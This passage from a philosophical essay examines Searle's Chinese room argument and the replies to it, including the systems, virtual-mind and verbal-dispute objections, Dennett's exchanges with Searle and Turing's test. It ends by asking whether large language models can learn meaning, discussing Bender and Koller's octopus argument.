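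The philosopher Jack Copeland makes a more cautious objection, which he calls the logical reply. As Damper reports it, Copeland says only that "the man does not understand Chinese" does not entail "the room does not understand Chinese". He does not claim that the room understands Chinese. Similarly, the fact that a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan does not entail that the organisation he belongs to has none there.

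Damper objects that the tax example is too different, because company law creates organisations that can hold assets and nothing similar is true of the room. But Copeland only needs to show that an inference of this form can lead from a truth to a falsehood, and the tax example does that. If Searle thinks the inference still works for understanding, he has to explain why.

Damper also thinks that the logical reply adds little, because one can read the systems reply as saying only that the system *could* understand. That seems right, but whether the reply says "does" or "could" affects who has to prove what. Anyone who says that the system does understand Chinese must give a reason, as Searle complained, but a critic who says only that Searle has not ruled this out need not, because Searle is the one claiming a refutation.

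Shaffer finds the same gap by reconstructing the argument in nine steps. The first six describe the story. Step 7 is the claim that if all this is possible, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Step 8 is the claim that it is possible, and step 9 is the conclusion. Shaffer thinks the story supports only a weaker version of step 7, with the conclusion that the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach his own conclusion, Searle has to add that if the man lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer calls the resulting problem "Searle's mistake".

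The added premise is more reasonable than Shaffer allows. If strong AI is the claim that whatever runs the program understands Chinese, and the man runs the program, then his failure to understand Chinese refutes it. The argument still has a gap only if something other than the man runs the program, or if running it produces understanding in something other than what runs it.

Searle also has an argument about size that does not mention syntax or semantics. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English and act as the nodes of a neural network. The Churchlands suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that no single man has, as a brain has features that no single neuron has. Searle grants the possibility but says it has nothing to do with computation, because one man working step by step can do any computation that many men can do at once. If he does not understand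 Chinese just by doing the computation, the gym does not either.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that understanding comes from doing the steps in parallel. It does not help against the systems reply, whose defenders will say that the one-man version also contains a system that understands, though the man does not.

### Memorising the rule book

Searle's best-known answer to the systems reply is to remove everything but the man. He imagines memorising the rule book and the contents of the baskets and doing all the calculations in his head, perhaps outdoors. "There is nothing in the 'system' that is not in me," he writes. Since he still doesn't understand Chinese, he concludes that the system doesn't either.

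But one thing can be entirely inside another and still differ from it mentally. An unborn baby, for example, can be awake while its mother is asleep. Searle could reply that the baby has its own brain, whereas the memorised program uses only his.

Computer scientists are used to two processes sharing the same hardware. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, a draft reply to Searle, points out that computers constantly run one program by means of another, called an interpreter. He thinks the man who has memorised the rules is doing the same thing. McCarthy calls the man's ordinary personality Man1 and the personality of the process he carries out Man2, and holds that only Man2 knows Chinese.

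The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a view of this kind the virtual mind reply, and describes how the philosopher David Cole defends it. If people ask Searle, as the man in the room, in Chinese how tall he is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast, the answers will not be about him, and his own memories and opinions will not affect them. A single program might even produce answers in both Chinese and Korean that describe different memories and, in each language, deny any knowledge of the other. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle. If Cole is right, Searle's failure to understand Chinese in the room is no evidence against such understanding, though the argument gives no reason to believe that it exists.

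According to Damper, Harnad considers the memorising variant decisive and dismisses the idea of another understanding system inside Searle as ad hoc. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it very implausible that carrying out the rules could produce a disembodied understanding that never affects the person's consciousness. Haugeland replies that the person's consciousness is irrelevant, because he is only implementing the other mind. A second mind would be strange, but strong AI already implies that a collection of beer cans could have a mind, so its defenders can hardly reject a second mind for being strange.

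Copeland thinks that Searle relies on the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of the person can do it. As a counterexample, he imagines fanatical AI researchers who take over part of someone's brain and use it to solve tensor equations without the victim's knowledge. Damper thinks this is too implausible to prove anything. In a tamer example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, Copeland says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper. Searle would probably deny that a part of the brain literally solves equations, so this example will not persuade him. But the principle also needs support, because it is not obviously true.

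The argument from the memorising variant has these steps:

1. The man runs the program in his head.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. Nothing else that exists because he runs the program understands Chinese.
4. So the program runs without any understanding of Chinese.

Searle needs Axiom 3 again at step 3. The story makes the first step true by stipulation and the second at least plausible, but it does not address whether there is a Man2. If syntax were never sufficient for semantics, step 3 would follow, because Man2 would exist only through the manipulation of symbols. Searle offers no other general reason to accept step 3.

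Searle does not need step 3 to argue against one version of strong AI. In 1980 he defined strong AI as the view that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind. In the memorising variant the man is the computer, so if he does not understand Chinese, that view is false. A defender can avoid this result by claiming instead that a running program *creates* a mind, which need not be the computer itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank was unclear about this in 1978, since he credits the computer with understanding in his paper's title but credits the program in the text. So the room may refute a claim that people in AI actually made, even if they could easily have made a different one.

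### The man's own report

Step 2 depends on the man's sense that he does not understand Chinese. Hauser thinks that Searle gives this impression too much weight. When someone doesn't know a language, it is normally obvious both to him and to the people who talk to him. In Searle's example, however, the people outside the room have excellent evidence that someone understands Chinese, and only the man's own impression counts against it. Hauser suggests that the man might understand Chinese unconsciously. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles and do not treat a person's own impression as decisive. Hauser therefore thinks that Searle's result assumes a view of the mind that his opponents reject.

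The man in the room says in English that he does not understand Chinese. But someone who asks in Chinese whether the room understands Chinese will presumably get the answer yes, since the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle trusts the man's denial and treats the Chinese answer as meaningless shapes. He has good reason to trust the denial as a report about the man, but whether the Chinese answer reports anything is part of what he and his critics are arguing about.

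Such answers don't prove understanding, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when ChatGPT was asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered yes. When asked about Searle, it answered that his argument applied to systems like itself and that it did not truly understand meaning in the human sense.

Hauser also mentions real people who followed rules without knowing what they were doing. He says that during the Second World War, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens) deciphered German naval messages by following Turing's procedures. They did not know what the work was for, but Turing conjectured that they were doing something intellectual without being aware of it. Newell and Simon studied people who carried out logical deductions "in the blind", and treated this as real deduction.

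These cases show that people can perform an intellectual task without knowing they are doing it. They are weaker evidence about understanding a language, because a person can decipher a message without understanding it. A clerk with the right key could decipher a Finnish telegram without being able to read Finnish.

Damper raises a different doubt. He learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and felt that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. Robert Abelson, who had worked with Schank, asked in 1980 when a person stops merely manipulating rules and really understands. Damper admits that a teacher helps a child make the connection, while the man in the room does not even know that he is answering questions.

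Tim Crane thought that a man who had memorised the rules and then went to live among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. This is plausible, but he would be learning partly from what people did around him, so it isn't evidence against Searle's claim that running the program is not enough to teach him Chinese. Most of Searle's critics accept that claim.

### Judgements about imagined cases

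In 1980 Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing it with Douglas Hofstadter. He meant that the story leads readers to a judgement without giving them a sound argument for it. Ned Block made a similar criticism at the time, saying that the argument depends on intuitions that certain things do not think, and that such intuitions can be wrong.

An imagined case can still be good evidence, as the forger's banknotes were, if people know how to apply the concept and the story includes everything relevant. The judgement that the man does not understand Chinese meets these conditions, since people have plenty of experience of not knowing a language. Nobody has comparable experience of systems made of a man and a gigantic rule book, so people have less reason to trust their judgement about whether such a system understands.

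Cole gives a reason to distrust the intuition behind the Chinese room. He imagines that each neuron in his brain is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons might find it incredible that together they produced someone who understood English, since none of them understood any, but they would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole's point is that we should not trust the intuitions of a part that carries out the process. Readers of Searle's story are in the position of one of those parts.

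The same encyclopedia traces this way of arguing back to Gottfried Leibniz. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill, and said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would not see understanding either, so failing to see it among the parts is poor evidence that it is absent.

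Searle relies more heavily on this kind of judgement when he replies to critics who propose a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the rule book with water pipes arranged like the neurons, and has the man open and close the valves. He thinks it is obvious that nothing in this system understands Chinese. But the man is now doing so little that his ignorance of Chinese hardly matters, and the example depends on the judgement that plumbing cannot understand anything.

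The size of the task raises further doubts. Hofstadter complained that no person could run such a program, so Searle invites us to identify with a non-human being and passes it off as human. Hauser says that a man with a paper rule book would be far too slow to hold a conversation, and that a man working in his head would make so many mistakes that the program would crash or produce garbage. James Moor concluded that neither Searle nor any other human being could be the person in the room.

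This is not a good objection to the logic of Searle's argument. Strong AI covers every possible system that runs the program, so it doesn't matter if the scenario is physically impossible, as Hauser concedes in a note. It is also unclear whether slowness prevents understanding. Tim Maudlin denies that it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we don't understand our own languages.

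But the impossibility of the task limits how much anyone can know about it. Damper compares the man who has memorised the program to Thomas Nagel's bat, whose experience we cannot fully imagine. Searle claims to know what it would be like to be this man, but Damper thinks he cannot.

Damper also accuses Searle of what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls undersupposing, which means leaving so much out of a thought experiment that readers supply different details and then argue about what are really different cases. Damper says Searle leaves out "everything" about how the program works. Searle does not explain, for example, how it stores knowledge of the world or how it would answer someone who asked what the question before last had been.

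The details of the program affect how far one should trust a reader's judgement about the room, even though Searle could answer that his claim covers all programs. One reader may picture a long list of prepared answers, and another a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a Chinese speaker. If both say that nothing in the room understands Chinese, the first has a much better reason than the second.

McCarthy proposes a way to gather evidence about the system without asking the man. A scientist could examine the memory of a computer running the program and try to match parts of it with Chinese characters, beliefs about the world and goals in the conversation. Suppose the match explained most of the computer's behaviour, assuming the computer does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thinks a substantially different match would then be about as unlikely to work equally well as all the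 air in a room is to collect at one end. He says we have no better basis than this for attributing mental states to each other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle agrees that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved exactly like a person, but only until we found out that it was running a program. It is not obvious why this discovery should change our minds. If Axiom 3 is true, the robot's program cannot be what makes it understand. Without the axiom, we would only have learned how the robot works, and we would still have the evidence that made it reasonable to attribute understanding to it.

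### How many people agree

Searle says that anyone can try his refutation for themselves, which suggests that one could test it by asking people what they think. He claimed in 1990 that many AI researchers, especially younger ones, agreed with him. Damper found that his students were particularly attracted to the idea that any intelligence in the room was in the rule book. These are informal impressions, and neither gives figures.

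In a London Review of Books review of Searle's 1992 book, *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Paul Churchland wrote that the responses to the 1980 paper showed an embarrassing lack of unanimity about where Searle had gone wrong. This disagreement is only weak evidence for Searle. It makes it harder to claim that his mistake is obvious, but critics can also disagree about which step of an argument fails when several steps do.

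The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. Nobody then had a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker, let alone one that a person could memorise, so he cannot have tested the case Searle describes.

Surveys of opinion could be evidence about whether Searle begs the question. If most people who are undecided about strong AI judged, after hearing the story, that nothing in the room understood Chinese, he could say that he was starting from common ground. They could still be wrong, just as most people in the 1860s would have wrongly said that there was no light in the Churchlands' room with the magnet.

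A survey would also have to ask about the man and the system separately, because many people who deny that the man understands Chinese think that the system might. It would help to vary the story between groups, for example by having a fast silicon computer run the same program in place of the man. If many more people said that the computer understood Chinese, their judgments would depend on more than the program, and the verdict on the man's room would be poor evidence about what programs can do.

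## Whether a truth about words can refute a theory of mind

Suppose Searle is right that Axiom 3 is true because of what "syntax" and "semantics" mean. People can learn a good deal from the meanings of words, and can even refute some theories that way, though critics tend to treat Searle's claim as a damaging admission because it seems that nobody could find out about minds by studying words. Whether Searle can refute strong AI this way depends on what kind of theory it is.

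### What meanings can show

It is tempting to think that anything that keeps growing forever must eventually pass every limit. But take a half, add a quarter, then an eighth, and go on adding half as much each time. The total never stops growing: it is 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. After n steps it is 1 − 1/2^n, which is always less than 1. So growing forever is not sufficient for passing every limit. Nobody has to measure anything to see this, and the proof may surprise someone who already understood every word in it. (Philosophers disagree about whether arithmetic is analytic, but the example shows what an analytic truth might do.)

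In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers generally doubts that analysing a concept tells us much about the world. He makes an exception for the mathematical concept of a limit. He thinks progress in analysing it was substantive because mathematicians need the concept for many other things, such as characterising continuous functions and derivatives.

The proof about growth works because the claim it refutes covers every possible case. It could not refute a forecast that a particular town will grow until it reaches the river. Strong AI, as Searle defines it, also covers every possible case, so the fact that Axiom 3 is analytic is no objection to using it against strong AI. But Searle offers no derivation of Axiom 3 that a doubter could check step by step, as they can with the proof about growth.

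Some theories of mind are explicitly about concepts, so an analytic truth could refute them. Thomas Nagel describes several in his review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for The New York Review of Books. Behaviourists held that to be thirsty is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Later philosophers identified thirst with a brain state, and said that the state counts as thirst because dehydration typically causes it and it typically causes a disposition to drink. Functionalists added that one can't specify the role of thirst without the roles of other mental states, since what a thirsty person does also depends on where she thinks there is water and whether she wants to live. A functionalist who claims that this is what "thirst" means is wrong if the word means something else. But Newell claimed to have discovered that intelligence is the manipulation of symbols, which is not a claim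 about the word "intelligence".

### Different meanings and different things

"Light" and "electromagnetic wave" differ in meaning, and people talked about light for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of an electromagnetic wave. Yet light is an electromagnetic wave, and Maxwell's opponents could not have refuted him by pointing out that the terms differ in meaning. Similarly, "has semantics" and "runs a program of a certain kind" might differ in meaning and still describe the same property.

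In the 1992 passage that Shaffer quotes, Searle begins with how people define programs, infers that a program cannot constitute a mind, and then says that its syntax does not guarantee mental contents. This wording makes it easy to miss the limit of the definition, which shows at most that the concept of a program is not the concept of a mind. Someone who has described a program has therefore not yet said anything about a mind, but it doesn't follow that a machine could run the program without having one.

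Searle might say that the word "sufficient" in Axiom 3 closes the gap, but that depends on the kind of sufficiency he means. Having three sides is *conceptually* sufficient for a polygon to have three angles, because anyone who grasps both concepts can work out that the first implies the second. Being an electromagnetic wave of the right frequency is not conceptually sufficient for being light, because someone in 1860 could have understood both concepts perfectly and still have needed measurements to connect them. But if light is nothing more than such a wave, being one is still sufficient.

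Searle may be able to establish Axiom 3 from the meanings of the words if it denies only that syntax is conceptually sufficient for semantics, but Newell could accept that without giving up his theory. The axiom contradicts Newell if it denies that syntax could be sufficient in the way that electromagnetic waves are sufficient for light, but the meanings of the words don't establish that. "Necessarily" in Hauser's modal version of the argument has the same two readings. The argument is valid on both, but on the conceptual reading it concludes only that nobody could work out from the concept of a program alone that whatever runs one has a mind.

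Searle has a reply that would be convincing if the subject were consciousness. As Nagel explains, physicists could identify heat with the motion of molecules only because they had set aside how heat feels, treating the feeling as an effect of heat on the mind. Nobody can do that when the feeling is what they want to explain. Searle made a similar point in a December 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. Relativity could correct people's intuitions about space because how space seems may differ from how it is. But if it consciously seems to Searle that he is conscious, then he is, so a pain or other sensation has no nature behind its appearance for scientists to discover.

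But Axiom 3 is about semantics, and in the same exchange Searle insisted that semantics is separate from consciousness. Dennett had suggested in 1987 that Searle was confusing meaning with the awareness of meaning. Searle answered that Dennett had misstated his position, and that the room shows the man does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. If understanding can be unconscious, then it can differ from how it seems, and scientists might discover what it is as they discovered what heat is. Searle could avoid this by making consciousness part of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that connection in his 2010 summary of the argument, but Axiom 3 does not state it.

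### Wakefield on the essence of meaning

Jerome Wakefield developed the comparison with scientific identities in 2003, following a suggestion by Ned Block. Wakefield thinks the Chinese room argument survives most of the usual objections, including Hauser's suggestion that the man understands Chinese unconsciously, but fails against what he calls the essentialist objection. He reads computationalism as a scientific theory about what meaning essentially is, not an analysis of the ordinary concept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the evidence for such a theory is how much it explains, not how well it fits people's intuitions.

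Theories of this kind often have surprising results in unusual cases. Tiny particles of gold suspended in water can form a ruby-red liquid, and someone who knows gold only as a shiny yellow metal would say that the liquid contains none. A chemist who says that it does contain gold is not misusing the word, and our intuitions about the liquid are no evidence against her. Wakefield thinks a computationalist can treat our intuitions about the Chinese room the same way, and that Searle begs the question when he relies on them.

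This objection protects computationalism from appeals to intuition but gives no reason to believe the theory. Chemists can explain gold's weight, melting point and reactions by its atomic structure. Computationalists would have to explain meaning by computation in a comparable way, and Wakefield doubts that they can. He suggests turning Searle's argument into one about indeterminacy. People ordinarily distinguish a thought with a particular content from mere symbol shuffling, and he argues that computationalism cannot explain the difference because the same computations fit more than one content. Searle raised this problem when he imagined reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves.

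Wakefield grants that his version assumes our thoughts have reasonably definite contents, which he considers plausible but open to argument. He concludes that computationalists need an answer, and that it is unclear what one would look like. If he is right, Searle's best argument does not need Axiom 3 to be true by definition. The argument becomes an objection that a theory of meaning fails to explain something it should, and computationalists could in principle answer it with a better theory.

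### Chalmers's test

Even if Searle cannot refute strong AI from the meanings of words, he and its defenders might still disagree only about what words mean. Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. He takes an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

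It can be hard to say what people mean by a word like "semantics", so Chalmers proposes a test that does not require a definition:

1. Ban T, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms for it.
2. In the vocabulary that remains, look for a sentence S′ about which the parties also disagree. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over S is not wholly verbal, or there is at least a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, unless the parties have simply run out of words for stating it.

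A disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. Chalmers excludes cases where this happens only because S′ settles what a word means. For example, two people who let the president of an astronomical society decide how to use "planet" could settle whether Pluto is a planet by finding out what the president said, but their dispute would still be verbal.

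Whether the dispute is merely verbal depends on who is arguing. Given the technical sense in which Schank used the word "understand" in 1978, it is hard to find anything about his story programs that he and Searle disagreed on once they stop using the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank himself said in 2015 that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, because philosophers usually choose their words with care.

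### Searle and the Churchlands without the disputed words

The Churchlands are a better test than Schank. Since they allow that Axiom 3 may be true, what they deny is this sentence: "We already know that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for semantics." Suppose both sides give up "semantics", "understand" and obvious synonyms like "meaning". They still seem to disagree about at least three sentences:

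- We already know that something could run any program whatever and experience nothing.
- We already know that the rules for handling a symbol leave open which things in the world it refers to.
- An artificial network with the same connections as a human brain would probably have a mental life.

Searle would accept the sentence about experience. The Churchlands would reject it, because they think he mistakes what he cannot imagine for what is impossible. But this disagreement may not be part of the dispute about semantics. The Churchlands say that, on Searle's view, the elements of "conscious intelligence" must have real semantic content, and they describe this requirement as a test for consciousness. Searle said in 1995 that his argument concerns understanding of any kind, conscious or not. If he means it, he could change his mind about experience without changing his mind about semantics.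 The two sides seem to have been partly talking about different things.

The sentence about reference is the best candidate for what the two sides are really arguing about. If both accepted it, they would have a good reason to accept Axiom 3 as well, and if both rejected it, Searle would lose the support of the chess example. The Churchlands think it is too early to say whether it is true. They point out that a coyote, like a person, can tell from a mound of fresh dirt that a gopher is around, and a bat can tell from an echo that there is a moth. They think scientists will need to know much more about how neurons code signals from the senses, and about how memory, learning and emotion interact with movement, to explain these abilities. They expect the resulting theory may force people to revise intuitions that now seem secure.

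Someone might object that "refers to" is just "semantics" under another name, and ban it too. The two sides could still say that two machines might follow identical rules for identical marks, although kiwis cause the marks in one machine and chess moves cause them in the other. Nobody disputes this. If they also agreed about what both machines do and whether either experiences anything, they would seem to have nothing left to dispute except which facts to call "semantics". Chalmers recommends treating many questions about meaning this way. He says that several interesting properties are closely related to the word "semantic" and explain different things, and that it matters little which of them gets the name.

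Searle and the Churchlands disagree about whether an artificial network could think, but this is mostly separate from their dispute about whether manipulating symbols could produce a mind. Searle's story about the gym does not persuade the Churchlands, partly because of its scale. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 10^3 connections each, so a faithful copy with one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection would take at least 10^14 people, or the populations of over 10,000 earths. They say that if anyone built it, the natural assumption would be that it could think. Searle sees no reason to expect that carrying out the computation would produce a mind, however many people take part. But the Churchlands deny that such a network manipulates symbols by rules, so even if Searle came to agree that it had a mental life, they would not take this to settle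 anything about symbol manipulation.

They also argue about what machines can do, for example whether a conventional program could recognise a predator against a confusing background as fast as an animal does. This matters a great deal to the Churchlands, who reject classical AI because of such failures. Searle grants his opponents a program that performs perfectly, so he could concede everything about performance and still keep Axiom 3. By Chalmers's test, then, the dispute over Axiom 3 is not wholly verbal, though much of what the two articles say could be true without settling it.

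### Words that may be too basic to replace

Banning words can make a real disagreement impossible to state. Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and all that happens in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they can't use the word "conscious", they can still ask whether the mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. Without those phrases too, they cannot state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to conclude that they never really disagreed. He calls a dispute like this *bedrock*, and thinks that disputes about what people morally ought to do may be bedrock too.

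Chalmers also thinks that few words deserve this treatment. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car, their disagreement is verbal. He thinks the same is true of "semantic" but not of "conscious". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dale Jacquette argued in 1989 that intentionality is a primitive concept that nobody can eliminate or reduce, and Chalmers expects some philosophers to count intentional states as bedrock.

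Searle could side with Jacquette and say that the exercise with the two machines left out what he was talking about. That would protect him from the charge that he is only arguing about a word. But it would make it harder for him to say that Axiom 3 is true by definition, since a concept too basic to explain in other terms has no definition from which the axiom could follow. He would have to say that people just see, by reflecting on meaning, that no symbol manipulation guarantees it, and the Churchlands do not see this.

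Chalmers admits he has no foolproof method for deciding which concepts are bedrock, and Dennett thinks "conscious" is not one of them. As Chalmers describes Dennett's view, once scientists have explained what people can discriminate and report, and the other functions associated with consciousness, any further question about consciousness is empty. So the test cannot settle an argument between Searle and Dennett, because they disagree about whether anything is left to explain after that.

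### Searle's charge against Dennett

Searle has accused his opponents of the same fault that they find in him. In his 1995 review of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*, he asked readers to pinch their left forearms and notice the pain. In the exchange that followed in The New York Review of Books, he accused Dennett of keeping the word "consciousness" while meaning "something different by it". According to Searle, Dennett applies the word only to things that an outside observer could detect and leaves out feelings, and so denies that people are conscious. Searle said that a science of consciousness on these terms "changes the subject".

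Dennett argued that people are wrong about something that seems obvious to them, not that he was free to define the word as he liked. People are convinced that they know what they are talking about when they describe the feeling of pain as something distinct from its causes and the reactions it produces. Dennett thinks this conviction is false, and that consciousness will remain a mystery until people give it up. In his method, which he calls heterophenomenology, scientists collect what people say about their experiences and try to explain it without assuming that it is all true. He says every scientist working on consciousness already relies on this method. One of them is the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, whose work Searle had praised while saying it left the mystery unsolved. Dennett agreed that Edelman's theory is not about "Searle's brand of consciousness", and said no scientific theory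 could be, but he still considered it a theory of consciousness.

Dennett's reply suggests that Searle is the one who wins by definition. If "consciousness" means something that no outside observer can describe completely, then any theory that an outside observer could fully confirm will leave it out, whatever its details. Searle denied that he was placing consciousness beyond science. He pointed out that neurologists use objective methods to study and treat pain, although a pain exists only when someone feels it. He also identified consciousness by an example, the pinch, and not by a definition. This is a fair answer but an incomplete one, because the pinch shows only that there is something to explain. Dennett disputes the further claim that what the pinch produces exists only from the sufferer's point of view.

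Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that Dennett has changed the meaning of the word "consciousness". He argues that if consciousness is a bedrock concept, people can share it and still make wildly different judgements about what is conscious. Some might say that only humans are, and others that flies are too. Searle says that consciousness is too basic to define in terms of anything else, so he has less reason than most to infer from Dennett's strange conclusions that Dennett is using a different concept. He could say instead that Dennett has a false theory about the same thing.

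Searle makes a broader version of the charge in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Nagel reports in The New York Review of Books that Searle thinks all materialist theories deny the reality of the mind, but that with most of them the denial is hidden, even from the people who hold them, because the mind is identified with something else. Functionalists are an obvious target. If a functionalist stipulated that "thirst" now means any state with the right causes and effects, a suitable machine could be thirsty by definition, and Searle could ignore the result. But functionalists usually defend their view either as an account of what the word already means or as a hypothesis about what thirst is. Either way, they have to take counterexamples seriously. Searle offers one, an unconscious zombie whose states have all the right causes and effects. A functionalist who says that such a zombie is impossible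 needs a reason other than her own definition of mental states, just as Searle needs a reason for Axiom 3 other than his definition of syntax.

### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing tried to avoid arguments about the word "think" by replacing the question. He began his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", by asking whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he observed, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He instead asked how well a machine could do in a game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also wanted to keep what the machine was made of from biasing the judges.

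Like Chalmers, Turing bans the disputed word and looks for another question to ask. His new question, whether a machine could pass his test, was part of the old dispute for those who doubted that machines could think because they doubted that a machine could ever hold a real conversation. But Searle and the Churchlands could agree that a machine had passed and continue their argument, since they all deny that passing is sufficient for conscious intelligence. Searle thinks a machine could pass without any mental contents, and the Churchlands think it also matters how the machine produces its answers.

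Other researchers have made similar replacements. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky described AI as the attempt to make machines do things that we would call intelligent, or that would require intelligence, if people did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* remarks that such formulations "duck the question" of whether the same actions show real intelligence when a machine performs them. In 2002 Simon and Eisenstadt insisted that nobody can settle whether computers understand without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test. They proposed that to understand a word is to use an *intension*, roughly a criterion that determines which things the word applies to. They concluded that some computers already understand, and that this is easier to establish for a machine than for a person because we can see exactly how the machine works. Searle could accept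 everything they say about how these machines work and still ask whether the machines understand in the sense in which he understands English.

Turing said openly that he was replacing the question of whether machines can think, and he did not claim to have settled it by definition. He allowed that there was some mystery about consciousness, but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his new question. Since his test replaces the original question, passing it does not by itself establish that a machine thinks. One can treat a pass as evidence of thinking, but Searle and the Churchlands would each dispute how strong that evidence is.

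Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. That could happen because people had changed what they meant by "thinking", or changed their minds about machines. To find out which, one would have to ask them what else they believed about the machines, without using the word "thinking".

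## The same charge against arguments that language models mean nothing

Searle aimed his 1980 argument at programs whose rules people had written by hand. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Instead of writing its rules, engineers train it to predict the next piece of a text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Several writers have argued that such a program means nothing by what it writes. Critics have answered some of these arguments much as they answered Searle, by objecting that the conclusion depends on a choice of definition.

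### The Chinese gym

In 1990 many people hoped that neural networks would escape the Chinese room argument, because their simple units all compute at once, as neurons do. Searle answered with his example of a gym full of English speakers, and added that one man working step by step can do the same computation.

A small example shows why he is right about the computation. Two men each hold up a card, one showing 1 and the other 0. At every whistle, each man changes his card to the number the other was showing, so the cards go from 1, 0 to 0, 1. A man working alone gets this wrong if he changes the first card to 0 and then copies it onto the second, because both will show 0. But if he writes down the old numbers before changing anything, he gets 0, 1. With enough paper and time, he can work through a network of any size this way, one unit after another.

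The same reasoning applies to learning, because training is also a computation. The man could follow rules for comparing each of his predictions with the next character in a Chinese text, then slightly changing certain numbers in the rule book. He could train a language model this way and still know no Chinese. If Searle's argument works for rules that people wrote, it also works for rules that a machine learned. Defenders of the systems reply can make the same objection in both cases.

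Learning does matter to Searle's question about what could make the symbols Chinese and not chess. With a hand-written program, the only possible answer was the programmers' intentions. A trained model's numbers come from millions of sentences by Chinese speakers, who often wrote about kiwis because they had seen or eaten some. On theories that tie meaning to a state's causes or history, this might be enough to give the model's states a meaning. But that history is not part of the program, because a computer that acquired the same numbers by accident would be running the same program. So someone who says that a model means something because of how it was trained isn't defending strong AI, and Conclusion 1 does not contradict her. To refute her, a critic has to show that this kind of training could not supply meaning.

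### A definition and an octopus

The current dispute began with an attempt to show that language models mean nothing. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to researchers who wrote that language models "understand" text. They said these researchers were grossly overclaiming if they meant anything like human understanding, and should have defined the term if they meant something technical.

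Bender and Koller define their terms. *Form* is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a digital text. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve by saying something, such as getting a listener to open a window. It is always about something outside language, though this may be a bank account or an imaginary world. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents. *Meaning* is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where people can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. A *language model* is any system trained only to predict strings of symbols.

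They illustrate their view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. A may be satisfied with this reply, since she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O does not know what sticks or bears are and cannot help.

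One can set out the underlying argument in four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and things outside language.
2. The data used to train a language model contain only forms.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So no language model can learn meaning.

Step 1 follows from the definition of meaning, and step 2 from the definition of a language model. Together they guarantee that meaning is missing from the training data. They don't guarantee step 3, because learners can often work out things their data don't contain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, since gravity produced those movements. They think people's concepts likewise produced the texts, so a model might recover something of those concepts.

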